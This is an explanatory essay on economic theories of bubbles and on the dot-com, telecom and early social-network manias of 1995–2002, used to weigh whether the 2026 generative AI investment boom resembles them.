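# Past investor manias over internet platforms and the generative AI funding boom

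## What counts as a bubble, and why economists disagree about it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Since 2022 investors have put very large sums into the companies that make it and into the chips and data centres that run it. Between 1995 and 2002 investors paid very high prices for internet and telecom companies, and later for social networks and virtual worlds, and many of them lost money. Does current AI investment resemble those earlier manias closely enough, in prices and amounts, to expect many investors to lose money again?

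The question became more pressing in November 2026, when AI shares fell. On 23 November the economist Dean Baker (2026) wrote in *The AI Bubble* that shares in many of the main AI companies were far down for the year after two bad weeks. Nvidia, the chip designer that had been the most valuable company in the United States, was the worst hit. Two days earlier, Katie Martin (2026) wrote in the *Financial Times* that US shares as a whole were heading for one of their worst years in two decades. Baker has no doubt that a bubble is deflating, but the economist Jason Furman is less sure. In a conversation that Paul Krugman (2026) published that month as *bubbel trubbel*, Furman said he is on different sides of the argument on different days.

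Some of this disagreement is about AI, but much of it is older and concerns what a bubble is and whether anyone can recognise one before it ends. A bubble is usually defined as a period when asset prices rise far above any reasonable estimate of fundamental value and later fall back. *What Is an Economic Bubble?* (2026), an explainer from the St. Louis Fed, one of the regional US central banks, gives much the same definition and warns that it can be hard to tell whether one is under way. The difficulty comes from how fundamental value works.

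### What a share is worth

Fundamental value is the present value of the cash that investors expect an asset to pay its owners. An investor who wants a return of 10% a year will pay about 91 cents today for a dollar that arrives in a year, and about 83 cents for a dollar that arrives in two. Discount every future payment in this way, add them up, and the total is the fundamental value. If next year's payment is D, payments grow at a constant rate g for ever, and investors require a return r that is higher than g, the sum has a simple form:

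P = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + … = D/(r − g)

With D set to 1, the table shows the value for several beliefs about growth at two required returns, and how much of that value comes from payments more than ten years away.

| Expected growth | Value if r = 10% | Value if r = 12% | Share of value from after year ten (r = 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 14 | 63% |
| 7% | 33 | 20 | 76% |
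| 8% | 50 | 25 | 83% |

An investor who requires a 10% return and raises a growth forecast from 5% to 8% should be willing to pay two and a half times as much for a share, although next year's payment is the same. If the forecast then slips back to 5%, the share should lose 60% of its value, even if nobody behaved foolishly. A change in the required return has a similar effect. At 8% growth, requiring 12% instead of 10% halves the price. Since most of the value lies more than ten years out, this year's accounts can do little to settle who is right.

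Robert Shiller, the Yale economist, ran this calculation on the whole US market in his Nobel lecture, *Speculative Asset Prices* (2013). He used a required return of 7.6% after inflation and tried two growth rates for dividends. The average of the previous ten years, 5.1%, gave the S&P 500 index a value of 1,292, and the average of the previous thirty, 2.5%, gave 669. The index traded between 1,494 and 1,802 in 2013. Both estimates were below the market, but one was nearly twice the other, and Shiller conceded that there is no objective way to forecast dividends decades ahead. The problem is much worse for a young AI company that has never paid a dividend than for an index of five hundred established companies with more than a century of dividend records behind it, and defenders of high AI prices rely on this uncertainty.

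### Kindleberger and Minsky: credit in stages

One tradition avoids the problem by looking at how people behave and borrow during a boom. *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (1978), by the financial historian Charles Kindleberger, takes its model from the economist Hyman Minsky. Its best-known chapter, "Anatomy of a Typical Crisis" (Kindleberger, 2008), describes the sequence such crises follow.

It begins with a displacement, an outside shock that improves the prospects for profit in an important part of the economy. In the United States of the 1920s the shock was the spread of cars, electricity and telephones; in the 1990s it was information technology. The displacement is usually real, which is partly why the later stages are hard to resist. Credit then grows. Lenders see few losses and lower their standards, and to avoid losing market share they follow rivals into loans they would once have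 refused. Borrowers' ratio of debt to capital may even fall because the assets they bought are rising in price, so the ordinary measures do not show the danger.

Euphoria follows when people buy mainly to resell at a higher price. In the late 1990s Wall Street analysts forecast that US corporate profits would grow 15% a year for five years. Kindleberger notes that this would have raised profits' share of the economy to 40% above its previous record. At some point insiders sell, newcomers become less eager to buy, and a period of distress begins, during which more and more people decide they would rather hold cash. Distress can last a long time. Tokyo shares rallied by more than 20% six times during their decline in the 1990s. Distress may end in panic, set off by a bankruptcy or the exposure of a fraud. The panic stops when prices are low enough to tempt buyers, when the authorities halt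 trading, or when a central bank convinces people that cash will be available.

Minsky (1992), in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, sorted borrowers by how they meet their debts to explain why credit becomes fragile. A hedge borrower earns enough to pay the interest and repay the loan. A speculative borrower earns enough to pay the interest but needs a new loan to repay the old one. A Ponzi borrower cannot cover even the interest and has to borrow more or sell assets. He argued that long prosperity moves an economy from hedge borrowing towards speculative and Ponzi borrowing. If the authorities then tighten money, speculative borrowers become Ponzi borrowers, many of them have to sell assets at once, and asset values collapse.

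Kindleberger's example is the lending to Mexico, Brazil, Argentina and other developing countries, whose foreign debt rose from $125 billion in 1972 to $800 billion in 1982. The debt grew about 20% a year while interest ran at about 8%, so new loans more than covered the interest on the old ones and the debt seemed to cost the borrowers nothing. Most of the borrowers effectively defaulted once the lenders stopped lending. The lenders had never asked where the interest would come from without their own money. That question became relevant to AI only recently. The economist Jared Bernstein said in the conversation with Krugman that cash flow paid for much of the early AI spending and that companies now borrow far more.

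The model is persuasive as a description, and Kindleberger answers the complaint that every crisis is unique by showing how much the sequence repeats. His reply to economists who think bubbles are impossible is weaker, because it mostly refers them back to the histories in the book. He also defines a bubble as an upward price movement over fifteen to forty months "that then implodes", so nobody can be sure of one until it is over. He describes the book as a study in financial history, not a forecast.

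### Shiller: stories and rising prices

Shiller stresses what people tell each other. In his account, news that prices have risen makes investors enthusiastic, and the enthusiasm spreads from person to person like an infection, along with stories that might justify the rise. These stories draw in more and more buyers, some of them envious of others' gains, and the buying raises prices again. Investors need not be crazy for this to happen. They move from one plausible theory of value to another, and as the price rises they keep noticing the facts in its favour and forget the rest. He also does not assume that a bubble must end in a permanent collapse, since the booms that ended in 1929, 2000 and 2007 were all followed by new ones within a few years.

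The feedback can also run downward. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Shiller applied the same thinking to predictions that AI will wipe out jobs, and warned that millions of decisions based on fear could help bring about what people fear.

Shiller turned the idea into a small model, and the model is worth following because it shows how much of the opposing view he can accept. Suppose the market has two groups. "Smart money" calculates the value of future dividends. Ordinary investors buy according to mood, and their demand per share is A. The number φ (phi) measures how much the risk of holding shares puts the smart money off. If dividends D and mood A stay constant, his equation reduces to

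P = (D + φA)/(r + φ)

With D = 1 and r = 10%, fundamental value is 10. Suppose the mood of ordinary investors is worth 30. If φ is zero, the smart money sets the price at 10. If φ is very large, the smart money stays away and the price is about 30. If φ is 0.1, the price is 20, twice the fundamental value. The smart money knows the share is worth 10 but does not push the price back down, because ordinary investors are unpredictable and betting against them is risky. In the full version, where mood changes over time, the price responds to news about both mood and dividends. Because news is unpredictable, daily price changes can look random even while mood drives the large swings.

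### Fama: a bubble must have a predictable end

Eugene Fama of the University of Chicago, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize with Shiller, bases his work on the claim that prices reflect the information available to investors. If a share were clearly overpriced, people would sell it and the price would fall at once, not a year later. In his Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing*, Fama (2013) therefore defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". In his view, research had found no reliable evidence that declines are ever predictable, so the word described nothing anyone had measured. "Bubbles for Fama" (Greenwood and two co-authors, 2018), the main statistical reply to him, starts from that definition.

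Fama says the press finds the people who predicted a crash only after it has happened. Robert McCauley, interviewed by LSE (2023), lists several successful forecasters: Kindleberger on the lending to Latin America, Kazuo Ueda on Japan in the late 1980s, Shiller on the late 1990s and the mid-2000s, and Robert Aliber on US housing and on Iceland in 2004–06. The list is impressive, but nobody can judge how good the forecasters were without knowing about any failed warnings. Chief Investment Officer's *You Can’t Spot a Bubble, So Don’t Even Try, Says Eugene Fama* gives an example of a failed warning by Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, who warned of "irrational exuberance" in late 1996. Investors who sold on his warning missed more than three years of large gains. Furman called Tesla a bubble in April 2017, when its market value passed those of Ford and General Motors, and the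 shares have since risen about 2,000%. According to WABE's *What’s A Bubble?*, Fama said he would be convinced if Shiller predicted the next ten bubbles, and Shiller thought he probably could if he lived long enough.

Fama has a deeper objection, which he calls the joint hypothesis problem. Nobody can show that a price is wrong without a model of the right price, so every test of the market is also a test of the model. He told Walker in *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?* that the two are "joined at the hip". Suppose a share that will pay 1 next year costs 50. An analyst who expects 5% growth and thinks investors should want a 10% return calls it a bubble, because the growth formula gives a price of 20. But 50 is the right price if investors want 10% and growth will be 8%, or if growth will be 5% and investors accept a 7% return. A later fall to 20 would not settle which case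 was true, because investors might have begun to ask for 10% again. The fall in AI shares in November 2026 therefore does not by itself prove that the earlier prices were irrational.

In *Valuing AI*, Jeremy Grantham (2026) of the asset manager GMO tries to define a bubble without a model of value. He counts any price more than two standard deviations above its long-term trend as a bubble. But this definition uses the trend as its estimate of value, and in a few of the more than 300 cases his firm studied, such as oil after 1970, the world had changed and the old trend no longer held.

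Fama's argument is strong against anyone who claims to know when a fall will come, but weaker against the view that prices can be far from value for years. He accepts part of that view. When asked about GameStop, a retailer whose shares a crowd of buyers had driven up, he told Walker that enough demand can push a price out of line, though he regards such cases as small exceptions.

His definition also leaves out rational bubbles, which *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) treats separately from behavioural bubbles and technology manias. In a rational bubble, part of a share's price rests only on the hope of resale. If that part has a 20% chance of vanishing each year, buyers will still hold the share as long as that part grows 37.5% in every year it survives, because 0.8 × 1.375 = 1.10, an average return of 10%. Fama's test does not detect this bubble because no one can predict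 a loss over the coming year, yet the chance that the extra part survives ten years is only about 11%.

### Three things people call a bubble

In arguments about AI, "bubble" can mean that shares cost too much, that companies have built too much data centre capacity, or that the technology will disappoint. People often take evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

Overpricing and overbuilding can each happen without the other. The Dutch tulip boom of the 1600s pushed prices too high but left no idle factories. If four companies each build enough data centres to serve 40% of demand, the industry has 160% of what it needs, although each plan looked sensible by itself. Investors who saw this coming may have already marked the shares down. Baker is referring to this waste of real resources when he writes that a bubble sends money to the wrong places, and a recovery in share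 prices would not undo it.

A technology can disappoint investors even if its shares were fairly priced. Suppose a share will be worth 50 if an invention works and nothing if it fails, and the chance of success is one in five. Leaving aside the discount for time, a fair price is 10. Buyers who pay that price will still lose everything four times out of five.

A technology can succeed while its investors lose money, and this possibility matters most for the comparison with the internet. Bernstein calls AI "probably a bubble" but also expects it to raise productivity significantly, perhaps transformationally. Both can be true because the growth formula values only the cash that reaches a company's owners, and competition can pass the benefits of an invention to its users instead. In Krugman's view, the technology of the dot-com years turned out to be very big, but the companies that spent the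 most on it captured little of the gain.

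## The dot-com and telecom boom, 1995–2002

Histories of the boom usually start on 9 August 1995, when Netscape, the maker of a popular web browser, first sold shares to the public. The company was sixteen months old and had never made a profit. It sold the shares at $28 each, and they closed that day at $58.25.

Hundreds of internet companies followed. Amazon listed in May 1997, after its revenue had grown about tenfold in a year, and by 1998 investors valued it at more than $14 billion although it was still losing money. Many newcomers, including early social networks such as theglobe.com and GeoCities, gave their services away and spent heavily on advertising because they expected whichever company got big first to keep the market. Toby Lenk, who ran the online toy shop eToys and had no experience in retail, thought of internet shopping as a land grab and planned to worry about the rest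 later, according to Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch's introduction to *Bubbles and Crashes*. The land-grab reasoning roughly fits what happened to Amazon and eBay, but it cannot hold for every company in a market at once, and eToys went bankrupt in 2001.

Most of these shares traded on the Nasdaq exchange, whose main index rose 85.6% in 1999. More US shares fell than rose that year, because investors were selling slower-growing companies to buy internet ones. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, sorted Nasdaq shares into five groups by the ratio of price to sales. The most expensive group quadrupled in value in about two years to March 2000, then lost more than half of that gain by the end of 2000. The other groups rose and fell much less.

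The Nasdaq peaked at 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000 and fell 25% in one week in April. Pets.com, an online pet shop backed by Amazon, closed in November, nine months after it went public. By then most internet shares had lost about three quarters of their value. The grocery delivery company Webvan failed in July 2001. Global Crossing, which ran undersea and long-distance cables, failed in January 2002, and the telecom company WorldCom failed that July. The Nasdaq reached its lowest point in October 2002, 78% below its peak, and did not pass its old high until 2015.

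Amazon's shares fell from more than $100 in December 1999 to about $6 in the autumn of 2001. The company survived partly because it had borrowed €690 million in February 2000, a month before the market's peak, and so had cash when investors stopped providing it. It made its first full-year profit in 2003, and its shares passed their 1999 high in 2009. An investor who foresaw in 1999 that online shopping would change retailing, and who picked the right company, could still have waited ten years to break even.

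### How prices got so high

Some of the demand for internet shares had little to do with what the companies did. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that took internet-style names, typically ending in ".com", in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the name-change announcement, the companies' shares returned on average about 74 percentage points more than expected.

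The study also found that the gain was similar whether a company did most of its business online or hardly any, which undercuts the efficient-market explanation that a new name tells investors about a new business. Many of the companies were small, and modest buying can move a small company's share price a long way, so the 74% gain is weak evidence of how investors priced a giant like Cisco. It does show that some buyers in those months paid for the label. Rau and other co-authors found that, after the crash, companies gained by removing the ".com" from their names.

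Even this evidence depends on an estimate of what the shares should have earned, so it is open to Eugene Fama's objection that any test of a price also tests the model used to judge it. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, found a case that can be judged without such a model. On 2 March 2000 the network equipment company 3Com sold about 5% of its subsidiary Palm, which made hand-held computers, to the public. It kept the other 95% and announced that it would distribute those shares to its own shareholders before the end of the year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share.

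Whoever bought a 3Com share was therefore buying 1.525 Palm shares plus a slice of everything else 3Com owned. The rest of 3Com was profitable, and it held more than $10 a share in cash and securities. At the end of Palm's first day of trading, a Palm share cost $95.06 and a 3Com share cost $81.81. The implied value of the rest of 3Com, which Lamont and Thaler call the stub, was

81.81 − 1.525 × 95.06 = −$63 a share

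or about −$22 billion for the whole company. Shares can never be worth less than zero, so one of the two prices had to be wrong. An investor could have obtained Palm shares through 3Com for about $54 each, with a profitable company thrown in, yet people paid $95 for them. The newspapers explained the discrepancy the next day, and the stub still stayed negative for 47 trading days.

Lamont and Thaler then searched company filings from 1995 to 2000 for parents that sold less than 20% of a subsidiary and promised to distribute the rest soon afterwards. They found 18. Six had clearly negative stubs, and all six were technology companies. On paper, buying the parents and betting against the subsidiaries earned an average of 10% a month.

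Hardly anyone could collect that profit. Investors bet against a share by selling it short, which means borrowing it, selling it, and hoping to buy it back for less before returning it. The brokers and institutions that controlled much of Palm's stock had generally agreed not to lend it immediately after the listing, and any shares that were available were expensive to borrow. The case therefore does not contradict the claim that markets leave no easy profits, the part of the efficient-market view that Fama defends most firmly. Lamont and Thaler describe the result as "market efficiency with very wrong prices". Their comparison shows that Palm was too expensive relative to 3Com, but not how far either price was from fundamental value.

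Ofek and Richardson's *DotCom Mania* extended the argument from a few subsidiaries to the whole internet sector. It used a Morgan Stanley list of 400 internet companies, whose shares returned more than 1,000% between early 1998 and February 2000. No reasonable g or r in the growth formula gives the peak prices. In earlier work, Ofek and Richardson had estimated that those prices required profits across the whole sector to grow faster than those of some of the fastest-growing single companies in history, while investors accepted a return of 0% for decades.

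Ofek and Richardson's explanation starts from disagreement among investors. Suppose half of investors think a share is worth 100 and half think it is worth 20. If both groups can trade, the price settles somewhere between. If the pessimists do not own the share and cannot borrow it to sell, they cannot influence the price, and the optimists alone set it. Ofek and Richardson therefore had to show that internet shares were hard to borrow. They used data from a large broker on the interest it paid short sellers on their cash deposits, which falls when shares are scarce. By this measure, 46% of internet shares were among the hardest-to-borrow tenth of all shares. They also checked options prices. A combination of options and cash can copy a share, and it should not be cheaper than the share itself unless short selling is difficult. The copy was cheaper in 36% of cases for internet companies,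 against about 24% for other companies.

The supply of shares was also small. Owners usually sold only 15–20% of a company when it listed and signed a lock-up, a promise not to sell the rest for a period, commonly six months. The founders, employees and early backers who knew the company best therefore could not sell while the public bought. Ofek and Richardson followed 305 internet companies through the end of their lock-ups. Trading roughly doubled at the expiry, and the shares lost about 8.6% against an index of internet shares from ten trading days before it to ten days after.

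They also report a much larger effect, about a third over six months before the crash, but most of it reflects the end of earlier outperformance rather than a fall. The shares had been beating the internet index by 0.23% a day before expiry and only kept pace with it afterwards. This is still consistent with pessimists gradually selling, although young shares might have slowed down for other reasons.

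Ofek and Richardson think lock-ups also help explain why the whole boom ended when it did. By the summer of 2000, almost $300 billion of internet shares had become free to sell, much of it since the previous autumn. The number of insider sales rose steeply from January 2000, and the companies were also issuing new shares. Between 1 March and 30 April, the internet index fell from 1,030 to 430. The timing fits their explanation, but there was only one crash, and the dollar value of unlocked shares was high partly because share prices were high. After the crash, lock-up expiries no longer had the same long-run effect. Ofek and Richardson suggest that the optimists had changed their minds by then, which is plausible but hard to test.

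### The professionals who rode the rise

Short-selling limits explain why sceptics failed to push prices down, but not why some of the most sophisticated investors in the market owned the shares. Brunnermeier and Nagel used the quarterly filings in which large investors must list their US shareholdings to study 53 managers of hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy clients and institutions. They chose the managers from sources published before 1998 so that later success would not affect who was in the sample.

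In March 2000 the hedge funds that Brunnermeier and Nagel studied had 31% of their share portfolios in the most expensive fifth of Nasdaq shares, which made up 21% of the whole market. The funds had raised that proportion from 16% to 29% in the third quarter of 1999 alone. Their filings do not cover short sales, so they might also have been betting against technology. Brunnermeier and Nagel checked this by comparing the funds' monthly returns with those of technology shares, since hidden bets against technology should have hurt returns whenever it beat the market. They found no sign of such bets except among specialist short sellers, who bet particularly against technology only from about July 1999.

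Two well-known fund managers fared differently after one avoided technology shares and the other bought them late in the boom. Julian Robertson's Tiger Management sold almost all its technology shares in 1999. Robertson was right about the prices, but clients withdrew about 25% of the assets of his Jaguar fund in the last quarter of that year. The withdrawals led him to announce the fund's liquidation in March 2000, just as technology prices began to fall. George Soros's firm had also concluded in early 1999 that the boom was about to end, but it then raised its technology holdings from under 20% to about 60% of its portfolio in one quarter. It gained from the last months of the boom. Clients withdrew money when prices fell, but the firm survived.

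Brunnermeier and Nagel think the other managers knew they were holding overpriced shares. Across the sample, funds' holdings of a technology share were largest one quarter before its price peaked, and the funds had already cut back by the end of the peak quarter. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings earned about 4.5% a quarter more than similar shares, while their other holdings showed no such advantage. But the period covers only twelve quarters, which makes skill hard to separate from luck. The funds also still had large technology holdings when the sector as a whole began to fall, so they seem to have timed individual shares better than the boom itself. Their behavior is hard to reconcile with theories in which informed investors bring prices back to value, and their record gives investors little reason to expect that they can sell AI shares just before the boom ends.

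Ofek and Richardson described a market in which individuals supplied much of the optimism. In March 2000 institutions held a median of 26% of an internet company's shares, against 40% elsewhere, and the largest pension funds held less in internet shares than those shares' weight in the market. Yet Griffin, Harris and colleagues (2011) found that from 1997 to March 2000 institutions bought more of the new supply of technology shares than individuals did. When prices began to fall, institutions sold and individuals bought faster, especially clients of discount brokers. The two accounts are compatible because individuals held an unusually large part of the internet companies, while professionals did much of the additional buying across the wider technology sector.

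### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

While investors bid up website shares, telecom companies were building the networks that they expected the websites to fill. Many of them relied on the same estimate, reported by the US Commerce Department in April 1998, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, traffic would grow about 12.5-fold in a year and more than 300,000-fold in five. In 2000 Reed Hundt, the former head of the US telecom regulator, wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999, and Business Week printed a similar figure that October.

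Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T Labs, looked for the data behind the claim and reported in *Internet growth myths* that nobody had produced hard data for it. In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, he and his colleague Kerry Coffman had estimated the real growth from what was known about the networks themselves. By their estimate, traffic doubled about once a year in the early 1990s, grew about a hundredfold over 1995 and 1996 together, and then returned to doubling about once a year.

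A hundredfold rise in two years is one doubling every 110 days, so the claim was close to the truth for those two years. The people who repeated it in 1998 were extrapolating from a growth rate that had already ended. The next table takes the estimates in Odlyzko's *Traffic Growth and Network Spending* of traffic on the US backbone (the long-distance links between cities and networks) and compares them with what traffic would have been from the same starting point if the claim had been true.

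| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days from 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 470 million |

Odlyzko's estimates are ranges because the companies did not publish full traffic figures, but no plausible error could explain a gap of several thousand times. In *Internet growth*, written in 2000, he called annual doubling unprecedented and thought it required new ways of planning.

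Odlyzko (2010), writing to a mailing list of network engineers, traced the source of the Commerce Department's estimate of internet traffic growth. The department had credited the estimate to UUNET, an internet carrier owned by WorldCom, and cited a paper by another company, Inktomi, which attributed the claim to UUNET's Mike O'Dell. In a message three days later, Odlyzko explained that for most of 1997 to 2001, O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore had been talking about capacity on UUNET's own network, but as others repeated the claim, it became one about traffic on the whole internet. A carrier can double its capacity by building ahead of demand or by winning customers from rivals, and neither makes the internet as a whole grow any faster.

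The news story that Neowin reposted as *wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut* blames the claim for leading more than a dozen companies to build expensive networks. In *Internet Traffic Growth*, Odlyzko also thinks that myths about traffic inflated the bubble. It is harder to establish how much building the claim caused. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 had opened the US market to new competitors, and lenders were eager, so some of the networks would surely have gone ahead without the claim. It mattered most as an answer to doubters, because each new network looked excessive next to the ones already under construction unless traffic was about to grow a thousandfold.

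### The fibre glut

Optical fibre is a thin strand of glass that carries data as pulses of light. To use a strand, a company must "light" it by installing lasers and receivers at its ends, and unlit strands are called dark fibre. By a widely repeated count, US companies laid more than 80 million miles of fibre between 1996 and 2001, but estimates in 2002 put the share in use at only a few per cent.

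Both figures can mislead. The mileage counts every strand separately, so one mile of a cable with 96 strands counts as 96 miles. Some dark fibre is also sensible, because digging a trench costs far more than adding strands to the cable. A careful company therefore lays more strands than it needs and lights the rest later. The waste came from duplicate routes, where many companies dug trenches between the same cities. New equipment made matters worse for these companies by sending many colours of light down each strand at once, so one strand could carry what had previously taken dozens.

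By the time he wrote *Internet growth myths*, Odlyzko had no doubt that there was a glut, and he expected traffic to take a long time to absorb it. In *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko allowed that supply and demand might roughly balance within a few years under the right conditions. Even a quick recovery in demand would have come too late for companies that had to pay interest in the meantime.

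Traffic grew, but the price of carrying data fell too fast for that growth to rescue network owners. Once a network is in place, sending extra data over it costs almost nothing, so an owner with empty fibre gains from any price above its small running costs, and rivals in the same position undercut it. If traffic doubles in a year while the price per unit falls 60%, revenue falls by 20%, because 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. In 2002 Odlyzko described revenues as undermined by overcapacity and the backbone as a commodity, a product that customers buy on price alone. The "last mile", the connection to each home and office, held the internet back, and the new long-distance cables did not improve it.

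### Why the networks lost more than the websites

Internet shares had lost about $1.75 trillion of value by November 2000, but much of that was never money that anyone had put into a business. If a company sells 20% of its shares for $100 million, the whole company is valued at $500 million. If the price then rises fivefold, the company is worth $2.5 billion on paper, and if it fails, newspapers will report a loss of $2.5 billion. The company itself could spend only the $100 million it raised. Later buyers may have lost much more than that, but their money went to the people who sold to them, and insiders' losses on shares they never sold were only on paper.

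A website could burn only as much cash as it could raise. Webvan, one of the most expensive failures, used up more than $800 million. A hundred failures of that size would have consumed about $80 billion, while US telecom companies borrowed more than $320 billion between 1999 and 2001 alone. Telecom investment during the boom totaled about $1.3 trillion, much of it financed with debt. In 2000, mobile operators paid the British government £22.5 billion and the German government about £30 billion for the right to run 3G services, and Europe's seven largest former state phone companies together took on more debt than Belgium's annual economic output. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel also lent money to their customers.

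Debt also spread the losses beyond shareholders. Website companies had raised most of their money by selling shares, so when one failed, the losses fell mostly on its shareholders. Telecom companies owed fixed interest whatever happened to prices. In Hyman Minsky's terms, many had become speculative or Ponzi borrowers, able to pay existing lenders only as long as they could find new ones. When they could no longer do so after 2000, they defaulted. The cables stayed in the ground after the bankruptcies, so the excess capacity remained, and a company that had shed its debts in court could charge less than a rival still paying its own.

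Global Crossing had about $12 billion of debt when it filed for bankruptcy. Its founder, Gary Winnick, had sold $748 million of shares before the crash. His sales are an example of the stage in Charles Kindleberger's sequence when insiders sell to newcomers. WorldCom had about $41 billion of debt when it filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in US history. Weeks earlier, it had admitted to hiding $3.8 billion of ordinary costs by recording them as investment, which made a business with falling revenue look profitable. Investors who had bought telecom bonds, supposedly the safer way to bet on the internet, recovered just over 20% of their money.

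## Social networks and virtual worlds, 1998–2023

Many of the websites that went public in the late 1990s had no profit and hardly any revenue, so most investors valued them by counting visitors. Dividing a company's market value by its number of monthly visitors gives a value per user, which investors can compare across companies much as house buyers compare prices per square metre.

Online communities, the forerunners of social networks, depended on this measure more than most because their services were free. In 1995 two Cornell students founded one of them, theglobe.com, where people could build web pages and chat. On 13 November 1998 it sold 3.1 million shares to the public at $9 each, and they closed at $63.50. CNNfn's *theglobe.com surges 606%* (1998) called it the best first day of any sizeable listing. The company had lost $11.5 million on $2.7 million of sales so far that year,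 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Theglobe.com Sets Record for 1st-Day Trading*. CNNMoney (2015) put its market value at $842 million, more than 300 times those sales.

The company received only $27.9 million, before fees. At the closing price the same shares were worth about $197 million, so investors who had been able to buy at $9 gained about $169 million. The University of Florida's *Big IPO Runups of 1975-2025* (2025) counts 117 listings that doubled on their first day in 1999, against 39 in the previous 24 years combined. Nasdaq removed the company's shares in 2001 because their price had stayed below $1.

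GeoCities, a larger rival that gave members free space for home pages, did better for its early shareholders. Yahoo agreed to buy it in January 1999 for $3.6 billion. These rows come from a table of value per user in InternetNews' *Yippee City* (1999), published that week.

| Site | Monthly users, December 1998 | Market value, 27 January 1999 | Value per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 27.4 million | $33.1 billion | $1,211 |
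| Lycos | 26.4 million | $4.8 billion | $182 |
| GeoCities | 19.0 million | $2.4 billion | $124 |
| Excite | 16.5 million | $5.5 billion | $335 |

InternetNews calculated that GeoCities would be worth $6.46 billion at $340 a user, the average market value per user of the leading sites. It settled on $300 a user, or about $5.7 billion, while admitting that it would be hard to earn advertising revenue from the site. But the average was a poor guide to the price of GeoCities, because investors valued Yahoo's users at nearly seven times as much as Lycos's, though the two sites had almost the same number of users.

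Yahoo paid about $189 a user for GeoCities, in its own shares. Those shares were worth about 11% of Yahoo's market value, and the purchase brought it an audience 69% as large as its own, less any overlap. That looked like a bargain as long as investors valued Yahoo by its audience, so Yahoo's high share price helped it pay a high price for GeoCities. GeoCities never worked out how to make money, according to WGBH's *Yahoo's Other Billion-Dollar Bets* (2013), and Yahoo closed it in October 2009.

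### What the visitor counts could predict

A user is worth the present value of the cash the company will eventually earn from that person. If a site earns a profit of $2 a year from each user, that profit grows 5% a year forever and investors want a 10% return, each user is worth $40. Justifying a price of $340 per user would take a profit of $17 a year on the same assumptions. Most of these sites earned no profit from anyone, so a value per user was a forecast of how much money visitors would bring in and how long they would stay.

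In *The eyeballs have it*, Trueman, Wong and Zhang (2000) compared the share prices of internet companies with their accounts and web traffic. They found no significant link between share price and net income, the profit left after all costs. Gross profit, which is sales minus the direct cost of what the company sold, did go with higher share prices. In most of their tests, visitor numbers and page views explained part of the price that the accounts did not.

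Investors in 1999 may have seen a young company's heavy advertising spending as an investment in future customers, even though it increased the company's reported loss. This could explain the missing link with net income. *A Rude Awakening* (Demers and Lev, 2000) found that the market treated advertising and product development as if they were assets before the crash, but stopped doing so after the spring of 2000.

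Takeover prices followed traffic even more closely. According to the University of Washington, three business professors studied 86 listed internet companies and calculated that traffic accounted for 77% of the price in a sample of companies sold in 1999. Their example was Blue Mountain Arts, an online greeting card site with 9.2 million monthly visitors and almost no revenue, which Excite bought for $780 million. Its owner sold it two years later for about $35 million.

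These correlations don't show whether the prices were right, because traffic would predict share prices whenever investors used it to set them, even if it were a poor measure of value. Better evidence for the measure comes from Wong, Trueman and Zhang (2001), who found that growth in traffic helped to predict internet companies' revenue between 1998 and 2000, beyond what past revenue could predict. They also found that analysts nearly always forecast too little revenue. But a company can raise its revenue every year and still lose money on each customer.

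Demers and Lev found that three measures of web traffic were still associated with higher internet share prices in 2000, when prices fell: reach (how many people visit), stickiness (how long they stay) and loyalty (how often they return). Companies that their model rated as overpriced before the crash also fell further during it, relative to sales. At least some of the mispricing was therefore visible beforehand, although a model that ranks internet shares against each other cannot show whether the whole group is overpriced.

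### The square law

A theory about networks made it easier to accept the losses. Around 1980 Robert Metcalfe, an inventor of the Ethernet system for linking computers, used a slide to persuade customers to build bigger networks. A network of n members contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 members make 45 pairs and 100 members make 4,950. If every pair is worth the same, the value of the network grows roughly with the square of its membership, while the cost of connecting people grows only in line with it. Call the cost per member C and the value constant A. The network breaks even when

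C × n = A × n², which gives n = C/A

If connecting each member costs $1,000 and the network's value is $10 times the square of its membership, the network loses money below 100 members and gains more and more above that. By this reasoning, a website with large losses might be too small, and the solution was to spend more on growth.

Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly (2006), in *Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong*, criticized the rule for its part in the boom. Odlyzko had also debunked the claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. The rule's weakness is that it assumes all pairs of members are equally valuable, when most members of a large network will never want to talk to each other. Odlyzko and Tilly (2005), in *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law*, proposed that value grows like n × log(n). This follows if each member's second most useful contact is worth half as much as the first, the third a third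 as much, and so on, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n grows like the logarithm of n for each of the n members.

The two rules give very different values for joining large networks. If two networks of 1,048,576 (2^20) members each join, the square law makes the joint network worth twice as much as the two were separately. The n log n rule makes it worth only 5% more, because the base-2 logarithm of the membership rises from 20 to 21. If the square law were true, internet carriers should always be eager to link their networks, but in practice they often quarrel over whether to do it.

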